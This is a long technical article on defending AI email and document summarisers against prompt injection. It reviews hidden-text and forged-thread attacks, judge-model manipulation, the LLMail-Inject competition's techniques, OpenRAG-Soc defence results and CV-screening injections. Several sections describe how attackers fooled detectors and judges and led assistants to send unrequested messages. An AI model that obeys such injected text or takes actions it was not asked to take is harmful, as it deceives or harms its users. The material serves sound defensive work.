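GauntletScore has the best balanced accuracy on the leaderboard for news summaries of several sentences, but it missed 24 of the 57 unsupported summaries. It also wrongly flagged about 25 supported ones, so only slightly more than half of the summaries it flagged were unsupported. The typical error in this collection was one wrong detail in a good summary, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. A false statement from hidden text could look much the same.

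GauntletScore was less accurate on **long sources**, with a balanced accuracy of 81.0% for documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. Each length band contains a different mix of collections, so length may not explain the whole difference. Even 800 words is short for a contract or a technical report.

Mujahid and colleagues used much longer sources, including science fiction stories and sets of research papers. They had GPT-4o reword summaries in seven ways that should not affect whether the source supports them, then scored both versions. The two versions often got different scores from AlignScore and one version of SummaC. MiniCheck's scores were steadier, though less so for sentences rephrased using a negation. The study had no human labels to show which scores were right, so it measures only how much rewording changes them.

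The human labels contain errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people who label a whole summary as faithful require every sentence to be supported. They had five language models judge each sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human labels with the mean and the minimum of those judgements. The human labels followed the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

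Zhang and colleagues then reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unsupported. People apparently pass a good summary despite one bad sentence, so they could also miss a single statement that came from hidden text. A strict checker can therefore lose points on these benchmarks for correctly flagging an unsupported sentence, and some of the false alarms in published results may be real errors that the annotators missed.

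Testing a checker on planted errors can make it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on a benchmark whose false answers came from a model told to make things up, and it scored 99.6% on F1, the combination of precision and recall used for *CrackedPDFs*. The same approach scored between 66% and 69% on two collections of errors that models had made unprompted. A developer who tests a support check only by inserting false sentences may similarly overestimate how well it works.

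Hidden statements could fall at either end of that range, so a realistic test set needs both kinds. A certification that the visible report never mentions should be easy to catch. A hidden price close to the real one resembles the changed quantities and reversed causes that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists among the subtle distortions in model-written summaries.

### What support checks miss

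Even a perfect support check would pass a summary that misleads by leaving things out. Suppose the visible text of a medical device review praises the battery, screen and price, but warns that the device overheats. A hidden instruction to be positive could make the model summarize only the praise. The source would support every sentence of that summary, but a reader might buy the device without knowing that it overheats.

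Tone can change in the same way. "The trial found a benefit in one of four groups" and "The trial found a benefit, though only in one of four groups" report the same result but leave different impressions. A summary can also devote three of its five sentences to a supplier that a 40-page report mentions once.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which studies manipulated web pages, uses a scale that includes such cases. A judge compares an agent's answer with a known good one and scores how far it has shifted towards the attacker's aim. An answer that mentions the attacker's product neutrally, with no false claim, scores 0.25 out of 1. An answer that presents the product as a serious option beside the correct ones scores 0.50. A support check would pass the neutral mention if the visible page named the product. However, the scale requires a known good answer, which an application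 summarising a new document doesn't have.

A partial remedy is to run the check in the other direction. A model reads the visible text, without seeing the summary, and lists its main points. The application then tests whether the summary contains each one:

*coverage = main points found in the summary / main points listed*

In the device example, the list would have four points and the summary would cover three, so the check would detect the missing warning. It could also detect the missing pressure limit in Li's manual, but only if the model had listed a figure from a footer as a main point. Asking the model specifically for warnings, limits, conditions and negative findings makes this more likely, and omitting those points does the most harm.

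Coverage is harder to judge than support, because people disagree about which points matter and a short summary must leave out most of a long document. A low coverage score alone is therefore weak evidence of a bad summary, but a missing safety warning deserves attention in a summary of any length. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark described in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, partly addresses coverage. Its judges first decide whether a response properly addresses the user's request, and only then whether the source supports it. This stops a model from scoring well with a safe but useless answer, though a one-sided summary may still count as answering the request.

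The support check can also help detect undue weight, because it already records which passage scored highest for each summary sentence. If most of the sentences rely on one paragraph of a long report, the application can tell the reader. Abstracts and conclusions need an exception because they would trigger this notice constantly.

### Injected text can reach the judge

A language model used as a judge is vulnerable to injected text, like the model it checks. The injected text may reach the judge through the reference or through the summary, since some models copied the hidden text into their summaries in the October 2026 invoice fraud.

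Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, measured how easily submitted text can sway a judge model. They used an automated search to find short texts that get a good verdict without containing a real answer, then tried the best ones on new questions. Judges were most vulnerable when deciding whether an answer to a maths problem was correct. With the instructions and the answer in a single message, the texts succeeded in 28% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 89% against the weakest of seven models. The texts rarely succeeded when the judge had to choose the better of two answers.

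A support check usually requires a yes-or-no verdict, as the maths task did. The comparison is limited because the attacker in the experiment wrote the whole answer, whereas someone who hides text in a document influences the summary only indirectly.

Presenting the untrusted text as the output of a tool made judges less safe in 29 of 60 comparisons and safer in one. Gros and Gleave had expected it to help, because models are supposed to trust tool output least. A plain warning in the system prompt did better on the maths task, cutting the rate from 43% to 2% for GPT-5.4, but only from 57% to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The warning didn't help consistently when the judge rated chat answers from 1 to 10.

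Since labels and warnings are unreliable, keeping the injected text away from the judge is safer. *CounterSteer* (2026) does this when it measures whether a defence against prompt injection makes ordinary output worse. Its judge compares two outputs but sees only the clean version of the source, so instructions injected into the source can't reach it directly. The outputs are unlabelled, and their order is reshuffled for every vote.

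Clean input for a support check is the visible text, taken from the displayed page where possible, with invisible characters removed. Instructions printed openly on the page will remain, but sending the judge one statement and a few relevant passages, instead of the whole document, leaves out most of them.

An attacker can also exploit the program that reads the judge's verdict. In the rating task, Gros and Gleave's program originally took the first score in the judge's reply, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to repeat a high score before giving its real, low one. Reading the last score instead greatly lowered the attacks' typical success rate. The program should treat a missing or unreadable verdict as a failed check, since an attacker may find it easier to garble the reply than to reverse the verdict.

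An entailment model is less exposed because it returns only scores and has no instructions to override. Misleading wording can still fool it, as it can any classifier. Pairing it with a judge model made by a different company than the summariser would at least avoid the shared weakness that Pfister and colleagues found in Gandalf's checker.

### Ordinary error or manipulation

Most unsupported statements are not caused by an attack. Vectara, a company that sells a detection model, gives language models a set of articles to summarise and counts a summary as containing invented information if its detector scores it below 0.5. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on this test in October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had an error rate of 5.6%, so newer models are not reliably better. These rates depend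 on the detector, which also makes mistakes.

Suppose that 10% of summaries contain an ordinary error and hidden text changes one summary in a thousand. Among 10,000 summaries, a perfect check would flag about 1,000 with ordinary errors and 10 with planted statements. Only about 1% of the alerts would come from attacks, so staff who investigated every alert as an attack would soon stop investigating.

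The wording of a false statement is only weak evidence of whether it was planted or is an ordinary error. A planted statement usually benefits someone, for example by promoting a company or giving a phone number to call, while an ordinary error more often garbles a detail. But models also invent flattering claims, and an attacker can make a planted figure look like an ordinary error.

The file provides better evidence. Checking the statement against both the extracted and the visible text, as described earlier, can show whether it came from hidden content. If neither text contains it, the application can look for a hidden instruction that might have produced it. It can also summarise the document several times with the hidden text and several times without it. A false statement that appears in most of the summaries made with the hidden text, and in none of those made without it, probably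 comes from that text. An ordinary error should appear in both groups or rarely in either.

The application can remove or mark an unsupported statement before identifying the cause, because the statement could mislead the reader regardless. It should wait for evidence that hidden text influenced the summary before quarantining the document or reporting its sender. Even then, the hidden text may be a speaker's notes or an outdated paragraph that someone hid and forgot.

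## Attacks that both checks miss

Sanitisation and the support check both rely on the visible text, and neither tests whether that text is true or whether a model should obey it. An attacker who puts a lie or an instruction in ordinary visible type can therefore pass both checks, although human readers can see it. As an application gets better at removing hidden text, a larger share of its remaining failures will come from visible text.

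### A fake email thread with nothing hidden

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026) describes a test of hidden text at the security company Forcepoint. An Outlook add-in sent each email to a script, which merged the headers and body into one prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. A reader saw 537 characters, but the model received 1,009. The extra text, which was white and set at font size zero, contained false details and told the model not to mention the notice. All ten summaries gave a false invoice amount of €46,200, and none mentioned the hidden text.

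A sanitiser could have removed that text. But the email combined invisible text with an instruction, so the test could not show whether the attack needed both. A second test, published on 28 September and described in the Japanese news article *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), separated the two.

The original email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. The researchers added a forged second message to the body, with its own From, To, Date and Subject lines, that gave the review date as 3 September and the invoice amount as €46,200. They left the forged message in plain view, put it below 30 blank lines, or hid it. They made each version with and without an instruction to the AI, and ran each of the six emails ten times.

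All 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, including the ten made from an email that contained no instructions and no hidden text. According to Forcepoint, the fake header lines led the model to treat the forged message as the newer information. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, describes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but a detector that looks for instructions would find none in that email.

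The two defences would have handled the three presentations differently:

| Forged message | Sanitisation | Support check against the visible text |
|---|---|---|
| In plain view | Finds nothing to remove | Passes the false amount |
| Below 30 blank lines | Keeps it, because a reader can scroll down | Passes the false amount |
| Hidden | Can remove it | Can flag the false amount if cleaning fails |

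In the first two rows, both amounts are on the page, and nothing in the text proves which is right. A support check that also records contradictions would flag the conflict. But later messages in business email often correct earlier ones, so many of these alerts would be false. An attacker who writes the whole email can also leave out the lower figure.

A coverage check, which looks for missing main points, would do better against the emails that contained an instruction. The summaries of those emails left out four true facts that the researchers had chosen in advance. Even without an instruction, 30 blank lines were enough to remove half of the correct information.

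The mailbox is better evidence of whether a message is real than the text of an email. A mail server stores each message separately and records when it arrived, whereas the forged message existed only as lines inside another email. An application can't just delete such lines, because a genuine forwarded email looks much the same. But it can label them as text supplied by the sender, and take dates and senders only from the server's records. Gibney also recommends separating the headers from the body in the prompt.

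Forcepoint did not test the forged thread against a summariser with safeguards, so it is unclear how much these labels would help. The September results come from one email program, with the model's random variation set to zero. Ten runs of the same email were therefore close to repeats, so the 60 runs amount to little more than six separate results.

Criminals already forge email threads to deceive people. According to Trent, the invoice fraud of October 2026 included fabricated reply chains as well as an invisible instruction. Removing the hidden text would have left the reply chains in place. Sublime Security's *VIP impersonation* (2026) is a rule for detecting a similar trick, in which a short email about an invoice contains a fabricated forwarded thread that seems to involve one of the organisation's leaders. A rule like this protects both the summariser and the human reader from the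 forgery.

### Text that people can see but do not read

Most people read much less of a document than they could. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, describes a phishing email with an old reply chain below 119 empty paragraphs. Only the size of the scrollbar suggested that the message continued. The email security company IRONSCALES found a four-line phishing message followed by about seventy blank lines and then a complete commercial email stolen from someone else's correspondence. The stolen text was meant to make the message look different to a filter, but an attacker could put an instruction for a summariser in the same place.

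A sanitiser can flag a long run of blank lines, and the application can then summarise the text below those lines separately. This wouldn't help with an instruction in the small print of a contract, where the layout is normal and few people read every clause.

A false claim can appear openly in the document and still pass both checks, because the support check only compares the summary with the document. The summary can at least attribute a supplier's figure to the supplier. For an invoice, the application could compare the amount with the company's purchase records, which the sender of an email doesn't control.

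Repeating a claim in a summary may also make it more persuasive. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Permiso's researchers used text in emails to insert phishing-style alerts into Microsoft Copilot's summaries. A reader might distrust such an alert in a stranger's email but believe it in the assistant's window. The same could happen with a false statement that was visible in the email.

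### Scattered instructions and instructions in pictures

An attacker can also spread an instruction across sentences that look harmless individually. Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026) describes instructions in plain English prose. A quick check by a limited model classified them as harmless, but the more capable target model extracted them. The text contained no invisible characters or unusual encoding for a sanitiser to remove. Acrostics in PDFs cause a similar problem for trained classifiers.

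Using a stronger model for the check should catch more of these attacks, but would cost more per document. Splitting the document into short passages before the check may let more attacks through, because no single passage would contain the whole instruction.

Words in a photograph or chart can also carry instructions to the model, unless the summariser receives only text from the page's code. Models follow some of these instructions, especially clearly legible ones. A sanitiser that tests fonts and colours doesn't check words inside pictures, and deleting every picture would remove charts that the summary may need.

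If the reference text comes from OCR of the displayed page, it includes the words in pictures, so a false claim printed in a picture will pass the check. If it comes only from the page's text, the check will flag that claim, but also every correct number that the model read from a chart. As with speaker notes, the application can keep the words from pictures in a separate, labelled part of the reference text.

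### What attackers try when they know the defences

The largest public collection of such attacks comes from a competition described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants attacked a simulated email assistant, which could read a mailbox and send messages, by writing an email to its user. They won if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant then sent a particular message to a particular address.

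The organisers explained how the defences worked, told participants which stages each attempt had passed, and did not penalise failed attempts. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 different texts.

Some attacks used the markers that separate turns in a chat, so that part of the email looked like a new request from the user. Others used several languages, altered characters or imitation HTML. Many used no technical trick. One successful entry read like a note from a stressed colleague who offered pizza and beer for sending a confirmation. Other participants added invented conversations about the email, or put the instruction in the subject line and kept the body ordinary.

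A sanitiser can remove the markers and undo some of the altered spelling, but the colleague's note contains nothing for it to remove or correct. A filter for known wordings would also work poorly. When the researchers grouped the texts by vocabulary, one method left 92,615 of them outside any group because they were too unlike the rest.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded at every stage. Evading detection also tended to weaken the attack. The assistant called the email tool in about 19% of the cases that a defence detected, but in only 4% of those that went undetected.

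The researchers later ran the detectors again on the attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool:

| Detector | How it works | Detected, first phase | Detected, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for signs of an injection in the text | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker | Compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | Asks a language model to identify injections | 99.4% | 96.5% |

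The rows for the classifier and TaskTracker show later versions than those participants faced in the first phase. None of the three detectors flagged any of the researchers' harmless synthetic emails, but real mailboxes contain many legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the classifier's low score to the resemblance between attacks and such requests.

The judge's 99.4% does not reliably show how well it would resist someone targeting it, because many of those attacks were written to beat another defence. On the hardest task with GPT-4o mini, 32% of the teams that tried eventually beat the judge, compared with 60% for the classifier. Successful teams needed an average of about 506 attempts against the judge and 89 against the classifier. A fraudster emailing a real company would seldom get as much feedback as these teams did.

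The attacks also worked on models that were not in the competition. When the researchers replayed them, GPT-4o made the forbidden tool call in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5 in 22.8%. On older agent tests, which rely on a few fixed templates, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 in at most 0.2% of cases.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the successful techniques. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4 mini and ten against GPT-5.2. No one refined these attacks after a failure, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. All these models are older than the current leading ones, but the gap between the two kinds of test is a reason to distrust a low attack success rate measured only with stock phrases.

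### When the model acts before it writes

In the two simplest tasks of the competition, the user asked only for a summary of recent emails. The attack succeeded when the assistant sent a message, whatever the summary contained. The order of events explains why a support check can't prevent this:

1. The assistant reads the emails, including the attacker's.
2. The model requests a tool call, such as sending a message.
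3. The application carries out the request and returns the result to the model.
4. The model writes the summary.
5. The support check compares the summary with the visible text.

By the fifth step, the message has already been sent. The check may not raise an alarm even then, because the summary may be entirely accurate. The hardest task shows the possible harm, since the assistant had to find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose email partly because Microsoft had already acknowledged a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an injected email could expose information.

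A summary can also cause an outgoing request without a tool call. If the application displays the summary while the model is still writing it, an image link in the first paragraph may load immediately, and its address can carry private data to another server. A reader may also click a link before the check finishes. Immersive's *Weaponizing LLMs* (2025) demonstrates an attack that led an assistant to assemble a malicious link and show it to the user. The application should therefore hold the whole summary until the check finishes, and should not load external images from it.

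Gibney told ReversingLabs, another security company, that a summariser allowed to send emails or approve requests is a "much higher-severity target". A visible instruction that spoils one paragraph of an ordinary summary could make such a summariser authorise a payment.

### What permissions, labels and confirmation add

Limiting what the model can do reduces the damage from any injected instruction, including those no detector recognises. A summariser rarely needs to send, delete or pay for anything, and without tools for doing so, an attack can only spoil the summary.

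**Marking untrusted text** makes the model less likely to obey visible instructions in it. One version, called spotlighting, puts random markers around the emails, replaces the spaces with a short string and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. On the hardest task with GPT-4o mini, 53% of teams still beat it. The smaller Phi-3 model may have failed to process the altered text at all when the input was long, so a developer should check that summaries remain usable. Marking does not protect against a forged message that contains no instruction.

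**Asking a person to confirm** an action adds a check before it happens. The request should show the real recipient, amount and content, taken from the tool call, because the model's description of the action may repeat the attacker's false claims. Someone who has read only the false summary could still approve a payment of €46,200, so the person also needs to verify payments through a source outside the email, such as the original order or a phone number already on file.

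These measures work better together. With all the competition's defences active on the hardest task, the share of teams that beat GPT-4o mini fell to 17%, and in the second phase nobody beat the full set of defences on that model. The second phase changed the detectors, instructions and input cleaning at once, so it's impossible to tell from its results which change helped most.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future detectors should consider whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the proposed action. A program can apply a simple form of the second test before any tool runs. If the user has asked for a summary, the program can block every request to send a message, however reasonable the email makes it sound.

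## Measuring and running the combined defence

OpenRAG-Soc, the benchmark in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measures how often models follow planted instructions when an application uses several defences at once. It tests question answering with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), not summarising. A program searches a collection of pages written like social media posts and gives the five best-matching passages to a language model, which uses them to answer the user's question.

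The collection has 6,200 pages and five carriers: hidden page elements (1,330 pages), text positioned off the screen (1,280), alt text (1,280), ARIA labels (980) and zero-width characters (1,330). The researchers tried an HTML sanitiser, Unicode normalisation that also strips invisible characters, and a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction:

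| Carrier | No cleaning | Sanitised | Normalised | Both, plus citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The first column doesn't describe a careless application. In every setting, the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

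### Which step stops which carrier

The two cleaning steps hardly overlap in the attacks they stop. Sanitising stopped 60 to 67% of the successful attacks that used hidden elements, off-screen text or alt text, and almost none of those that used zero-width characters. Normalising stopped two thirds of the zero-width attacks, which it was meant for, and almost none of the others, so its average across all attacks makes it look nearly useless.

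Sanitising could not have stopped everything, because the researchers class 3,090 of the pages as visible variants and their sanitiser is meant to preserve visible text. The rate for ARIA labels also barely moved, from 9.6% to 9.3%, probably because of a default setting. The benchmark's named sanitiser is DOMPurify, which removes malicious scripts from HTML before a browser runs them. According to its documentation, Cure53's *DOMPurify*, the tool keeps ARIA attributes unless the developer forbids them. It also permits CSS by default, so the researchers probably added their own rules for hidden and off-screen elements but not for ARIA labels. A developer who borrows a sanitiser from browser security should check what each default setting lets through to the model.

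If sanitising and normalising each worked as well on their own carriers when combined as they did separately, together they would lower the average attack rate to about 10%. The benchmark doesn't include a result for that combination, but the citation rule probably accounts for most of the further drop to 4.7%. The rule is also the most plausible reason that the ARIA attack rate fell to 5.1%, since neither cleaning step affected those attacks.

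OpenRAG-Soc tests a citation rule, which is weaker than a support check, so its results can't show what a check against the visible text would add. It also counts only obeyed instructions, so its results don't cover hidden false facts.

### Adaptive attacks and the failures that remain

The researchers repeated the test on 2,350 real blog posts, documentation pages and forum pages. They used the original instructions and then a set adapted to get past defences:

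| Defence | Original instructions | Adapted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalising | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitising | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The adapted attacks were stronger, but the full set of defences still stopped about 81% of those that would have succeeded without them, the same share as before. These attackers knew less than the participants in the email competition, who learned which defences each attempt had passed. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* leaves testing against attackers who know the system's prompts to future work.

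With the defences on, visible instructions made up 49% of the remaining failures. Another 31% came from zero-width or look-alike characters inside blocks of code, which normalisation can miss. In the other 20%, the user's question resembled the injected task. Summarisers are especially vulnerable to this last kind of failure, because a planted request for a summary with a particular emphasis closely resembles what the user asked for.

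### Why the zero-width attacks succeeded so often

The models in OpenRAG-Soc followed 23.2% of the zero-width instructions. In Reverse CAPTCHA, where invisible characters encoded the whole message, Graves found that models followed at most 1.1% of instructions when they had no tool and no hint.

Zero-width characters can also sit between the letters of an ordinary sentence, as in *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a benchmark for software that screens CVs. They keep a phrase filter from recognising the sentence, but a model can often still read it, and so can a person unless something else hides it.

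*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* doesn't specify which method it used. It repeatedly mentions zero-width characters together with look-alike letters, which suggests that the characters disguised a written instruction. That would explain the high success rate, but not why normalising cut it to 7.8%, because removing the characters would leave the instruction in the prompt in plain letters. If the characters instead encoded the whole instruction, deleting them would remove it, but small open models would have had to decode it unaided, which Graves's commercial models almost never did.

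The published description doesn't settle this, so the 23.2% is weak evidence that models readily obey invisible text. A developer should test encoded and disguised messages separately, because stripping hidden text removes an encoded message but only reveals a disguised one, which then needs another defence.

### What the defences cost

Cleaning added little delay. The median response took 1,005 milliseconds without defences; sanitising added 31 milliseconds and normalising added 5. Among slow responses (the 95th percentile), sanitising added 154 milliseconds to a baseline of 2,080. With both steps on, the share of questions the system could answer fell by 1.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

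The benchmark does not report a separate delay for the citation rule, which is probably the slowest part because the model has to rewrite every sentence that lacks a citation. A related method, in which the model criticises and regenerates its answer, added 70 milliseconds to the delay from the full set of defences. It lowered attack success by another 0.6 points and answerability by 1.1 points.

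These small delays come from applying rules to HTML source. Rendering each page to find out what a person can see takes seconds.

### How far the percentages apply

OpenRAG-Soc used four language models, all from 2024 or earlier: Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models, including newer ones, on real injections from the web, no group of models followed more than 8% of them. The two studies also used different instructions, so the age of the models can't explain the whole gap between their results. OpenRAG-Soc is more useful for showing which defence affects which carrier than for predicting how often a current product will fail.

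A program, not a person, decided whether each answer had followed the instruction, and the researchers checked its decisions against human labels. They state that this audit covered 1,200 answers, but its results add up to 1,400:

| | Program reported a success | Program reported no success |
|---|---|---|
| People saw a success | 498 | 62 |
| People saw no success | 43 | 797 |

The stated precision (0.92), recall (0.89) and share of real successes (about 40%) all match the table, so the figure of 1,200 is probably the mistake.

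The more important problem in the table is that the program wrongly reported a success in 43 of 840 cases, or 5.1%. At that rate, it would report a success rate above 4.7% even if every attack had failed. The audited answers may have been unusually difficult, because when people relabelled part of the final results, the averages moved by no more than 0.8 points. Even so, small differences between the carriers in the last column of the main results mean little.

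### How many alerts will be real

An application that scans incoming files also needs to know how many alerts it will produce. This depends on the false alarm rate and on how many files contain an attack:

*false alarms = harmless files × false alarm rate*

*share of alerts that are real = attacks found / (attacks found + false alarms)*

Suppose 100 of 100,000 documents contain a hidden instruction and a detector finds all of them. At the 0.092% false alarm rate that Murray measured for PhantomLint on conference papers, there would also be about 92 false alarms, so just over half of the alerts would be real. The hybrid detector in *CrackedPDFs* wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files. At that rate, there would be about 4,000 false alarms, and only one alert in 41 would be real. If a person needs three minutes to check each alert, PhantomLint's alerts would take about ten hours to check and the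 hybrid detector's would take more than 200.

The 4% is probably too high for ordinary files, because it comes mostly from the benchmark's matched controls. But the number of attacks matters as much as the detector. In the table, the detector again finds every attack among 100,000 documents:

| Documents with an attack | Real alerts at a 0.092% false alarm rate | Real alerts at a 4% false alarm rate |
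|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 20% |

The top row is close to what Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. The bottom row is realistic for CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening software.

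More than 90% of those CVs contained no instruction. Applicants had mostly hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Among 100,000 CVs, a detector that looks only for instructions would find roughly 70 of the 1,000 with hidden text, so even at the 0.092% rate fewer than half of its alerts would be real.

Detectors that read only the extracted text did badly for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two each found 7% or less of those 100. The third, DataSentinel, found 87%, but only 0.9% of the CVs it flagged contained hidden text, slightly below the 1% expected from picking CVs at random.

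### How long a scan takes

PhantomLint took about 68 seconds per paper, so 100,000 similar papers would take one machine about 79 days. The work is easy to divide among machines, but the total computing time stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues reduced processing time and model fees by checking CVs in two stages. Rules first look for tiny, pale or barely printed text, and a language model then judges only the suspicious excerpts from the roughly 2% of CVs that the rules flag. This took 1.35 seconds per file on average, compared with 24.82 seconds for a second detector, in which a vision model compares every page image with all the extracted text. For 100,000 CVs, the two-stage check would take about 38 hours and cost about $10 in model fees, while the second detector would take about 29 days and cost about $1,340.

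Manual review confirmed 86.1% of the faster detector's alerts and 92.7% of the slower one's. The faster detector's false alerts included decorative text, fragments of watermarks left by file conversion, and unusual headers and footers. The vision model sometimes claimed that text in plain view was hidden. It also timed out on some long CVs, so an application needs a rule for files it can't finish checking. Treating them as safe would let an attacker evade the check by making the file longer.

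The two detectors made different mistakes, which makes their agreement valuable. In reviews of flagged CVs, the text was a real attempt at manipulation in:

- all 100 of those sampled from the 517 that both detectors had flagged
- 60 of the 100 sampled from those that only the rule-based detector had flagged
- 41 of the 85 that only the vision model had flagged

The evidence about missed attacks is much weaker. The reviewers also read 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. But that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed CVs, or some 1,800, twice as many as the two detectors flagged between them. An organisation that wants to know what its scanner misses needs to check a much larger sample of unflagged files.

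### Building a test set

Published rates depend so heavily on the documents and models that an organisation should measure its own system. The simplest method is to take ordinary documents from the real workload and make several versions of each:

| Version | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | A normal summary and no alert |
| A visible quotation from an attack, as in a news article | The summary may mention it but doesn't obey it |
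| Legitimate hidden text, such as speaker notes | The application follows its policy and doesn't quarantine the file |
| A neutral hidden sentence | The sentence appears in neither the prompt nor the summary |
| A hidden instruction of the same length | The summary doesn't change, and the log records a finding |
| A hidden false fact | The summary omits the fact, and the log records a finding |

Comparing an added instruction with a neutral sentence separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of extra text. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) uses this design to study sites that show AI visitors a different page. Its test server has 40 pages, each with an unaltered control and 36 variants. Some variants remove or replace content. Others use one of five channels to add 12, 60 or 300 words that are either neutral or addressed to an AI agent.

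Every planted sentence should contain a unique marker, so that a program can check whether the sentence survived extraction, entered the prompt and appeared in the summary. A clean summary alone doesn't show that the sanitiser worked, because the parser may have dropped the text by chance. *CrackedPDFs* avoids a similar mistake by accepting an injected file only if a program can extract the hidden text from it. Markers should stay out of any classifier's training data.

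The test set should cover every file format the application accepts, as the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends, because text can be hidden in different places in each format. The results should list each carrier separately. In OpenRAG-Soc, the sanitiser achieved an average improvement of nearly half but failed on ARIA labels, which the average alone would not have shown.

**Turning defences off one at a time** shows what each contributes. The support check in particular needs a run without sanitisation, since otherwise it has almost no planted statements to catch. Barach did this with 72 injected CVs:

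| Defences in use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removing suspicious phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden markup | 33.3% |
| Both of these, plus character normalisation | 16.7% |
| Only markers that label the CV as untrusted data | 0% |

The last row is an assumption, because Barach used a simulated model that never obeys text between the markers, and real models sometimes do. The rest of the table still illustrates the method well, and the method runs quickly and gives the same result each time. Before release, the developer has to repeat the test with the real model.

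Barach also counts an attack as successful only if it affects the outcome, for example by raising the candidate's score by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same CV without the hidden text. For a summary, the equivalent is a planted statement, a missing warning or an action the user didn't request. Two summaries of the same clean document can differ, so the developer should summarise the clean version several times too.

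The number of test files limits what a good result can show. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a successful attack to show that a carrier succeeds less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 harmless documents without an alert to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

### Testing again after each change

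A sanitiser can stop working even if nobody edits it. Cure53 warns that changing HTML after cleaning can undo the cleaning. It also warns that some older versions of jsdom, the library that DOMPurify needs to run on a server, let attacks through even when DOMPurify works correctly. A new parser may also return text, such as hidden layers in a PDF, that the old one left out.

The whole test set should therefore run after every change to the parser, the sanitiser, the prompt or the model. Barach runs the benchmark automatically on every proposed code change and blocks the change unless the defences still prevent at least 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Tests for a summariser should set a similar threshold for each carrier, and another for harmless documents, because a sanitiser that deletes everything would pass a test that counted only attacks.

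Services that process files for a company can change their parser or model without notice. Sending a small set of planted files through the live system every day would reveal such a change. A sudden jump in alerts might also reveal one, but a faulty rule could be the cause instead.

### Strip, warn, quarantine or ask

Most hidden content is harmless, and a false accusation can hurt someone. The response should therefore depend on what the text could do and how strong the evidence is:

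| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Stray invisible characters, code comments or empty hidden elements | Strip silently and log |
| Hidden text that makes a factual claim | Leave it out of the summary and warn the reader |
| A summary statement that the visible text doesn't support | Remove or mark the statement and warn the reader |
| A hidden instruction to an AI system, found by two different methods | Quarantine the file until someone has reviewed it |
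| Checks that disagree or can't finish | Ask a person |
| A result that could cost someone a job or trigger a payment | Ask a person |

**Silent stripping** suits content that no reader would miss. If the application warned about every hidden item, people would soon ignore the warnings.

The application should warn the reader how much text it removed and where the text was, without quoting it. Hidden text may contain a false support number or a malicious link, and repeating it in the warning would show the reader the attacker's content. A reader who needs the text can open the original in a separate viewer.

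Quarantining a document requires stronger evidence because it can delay a genuine invoice or application. The CV results suggest requiring that two methods that fail in different ways both flag the document, such as structural rules and a comparison with the page image. Two text classifiers would not be independent enough. Where speed matters more, the system can hold the original and deliver a summary made only from the visible text.

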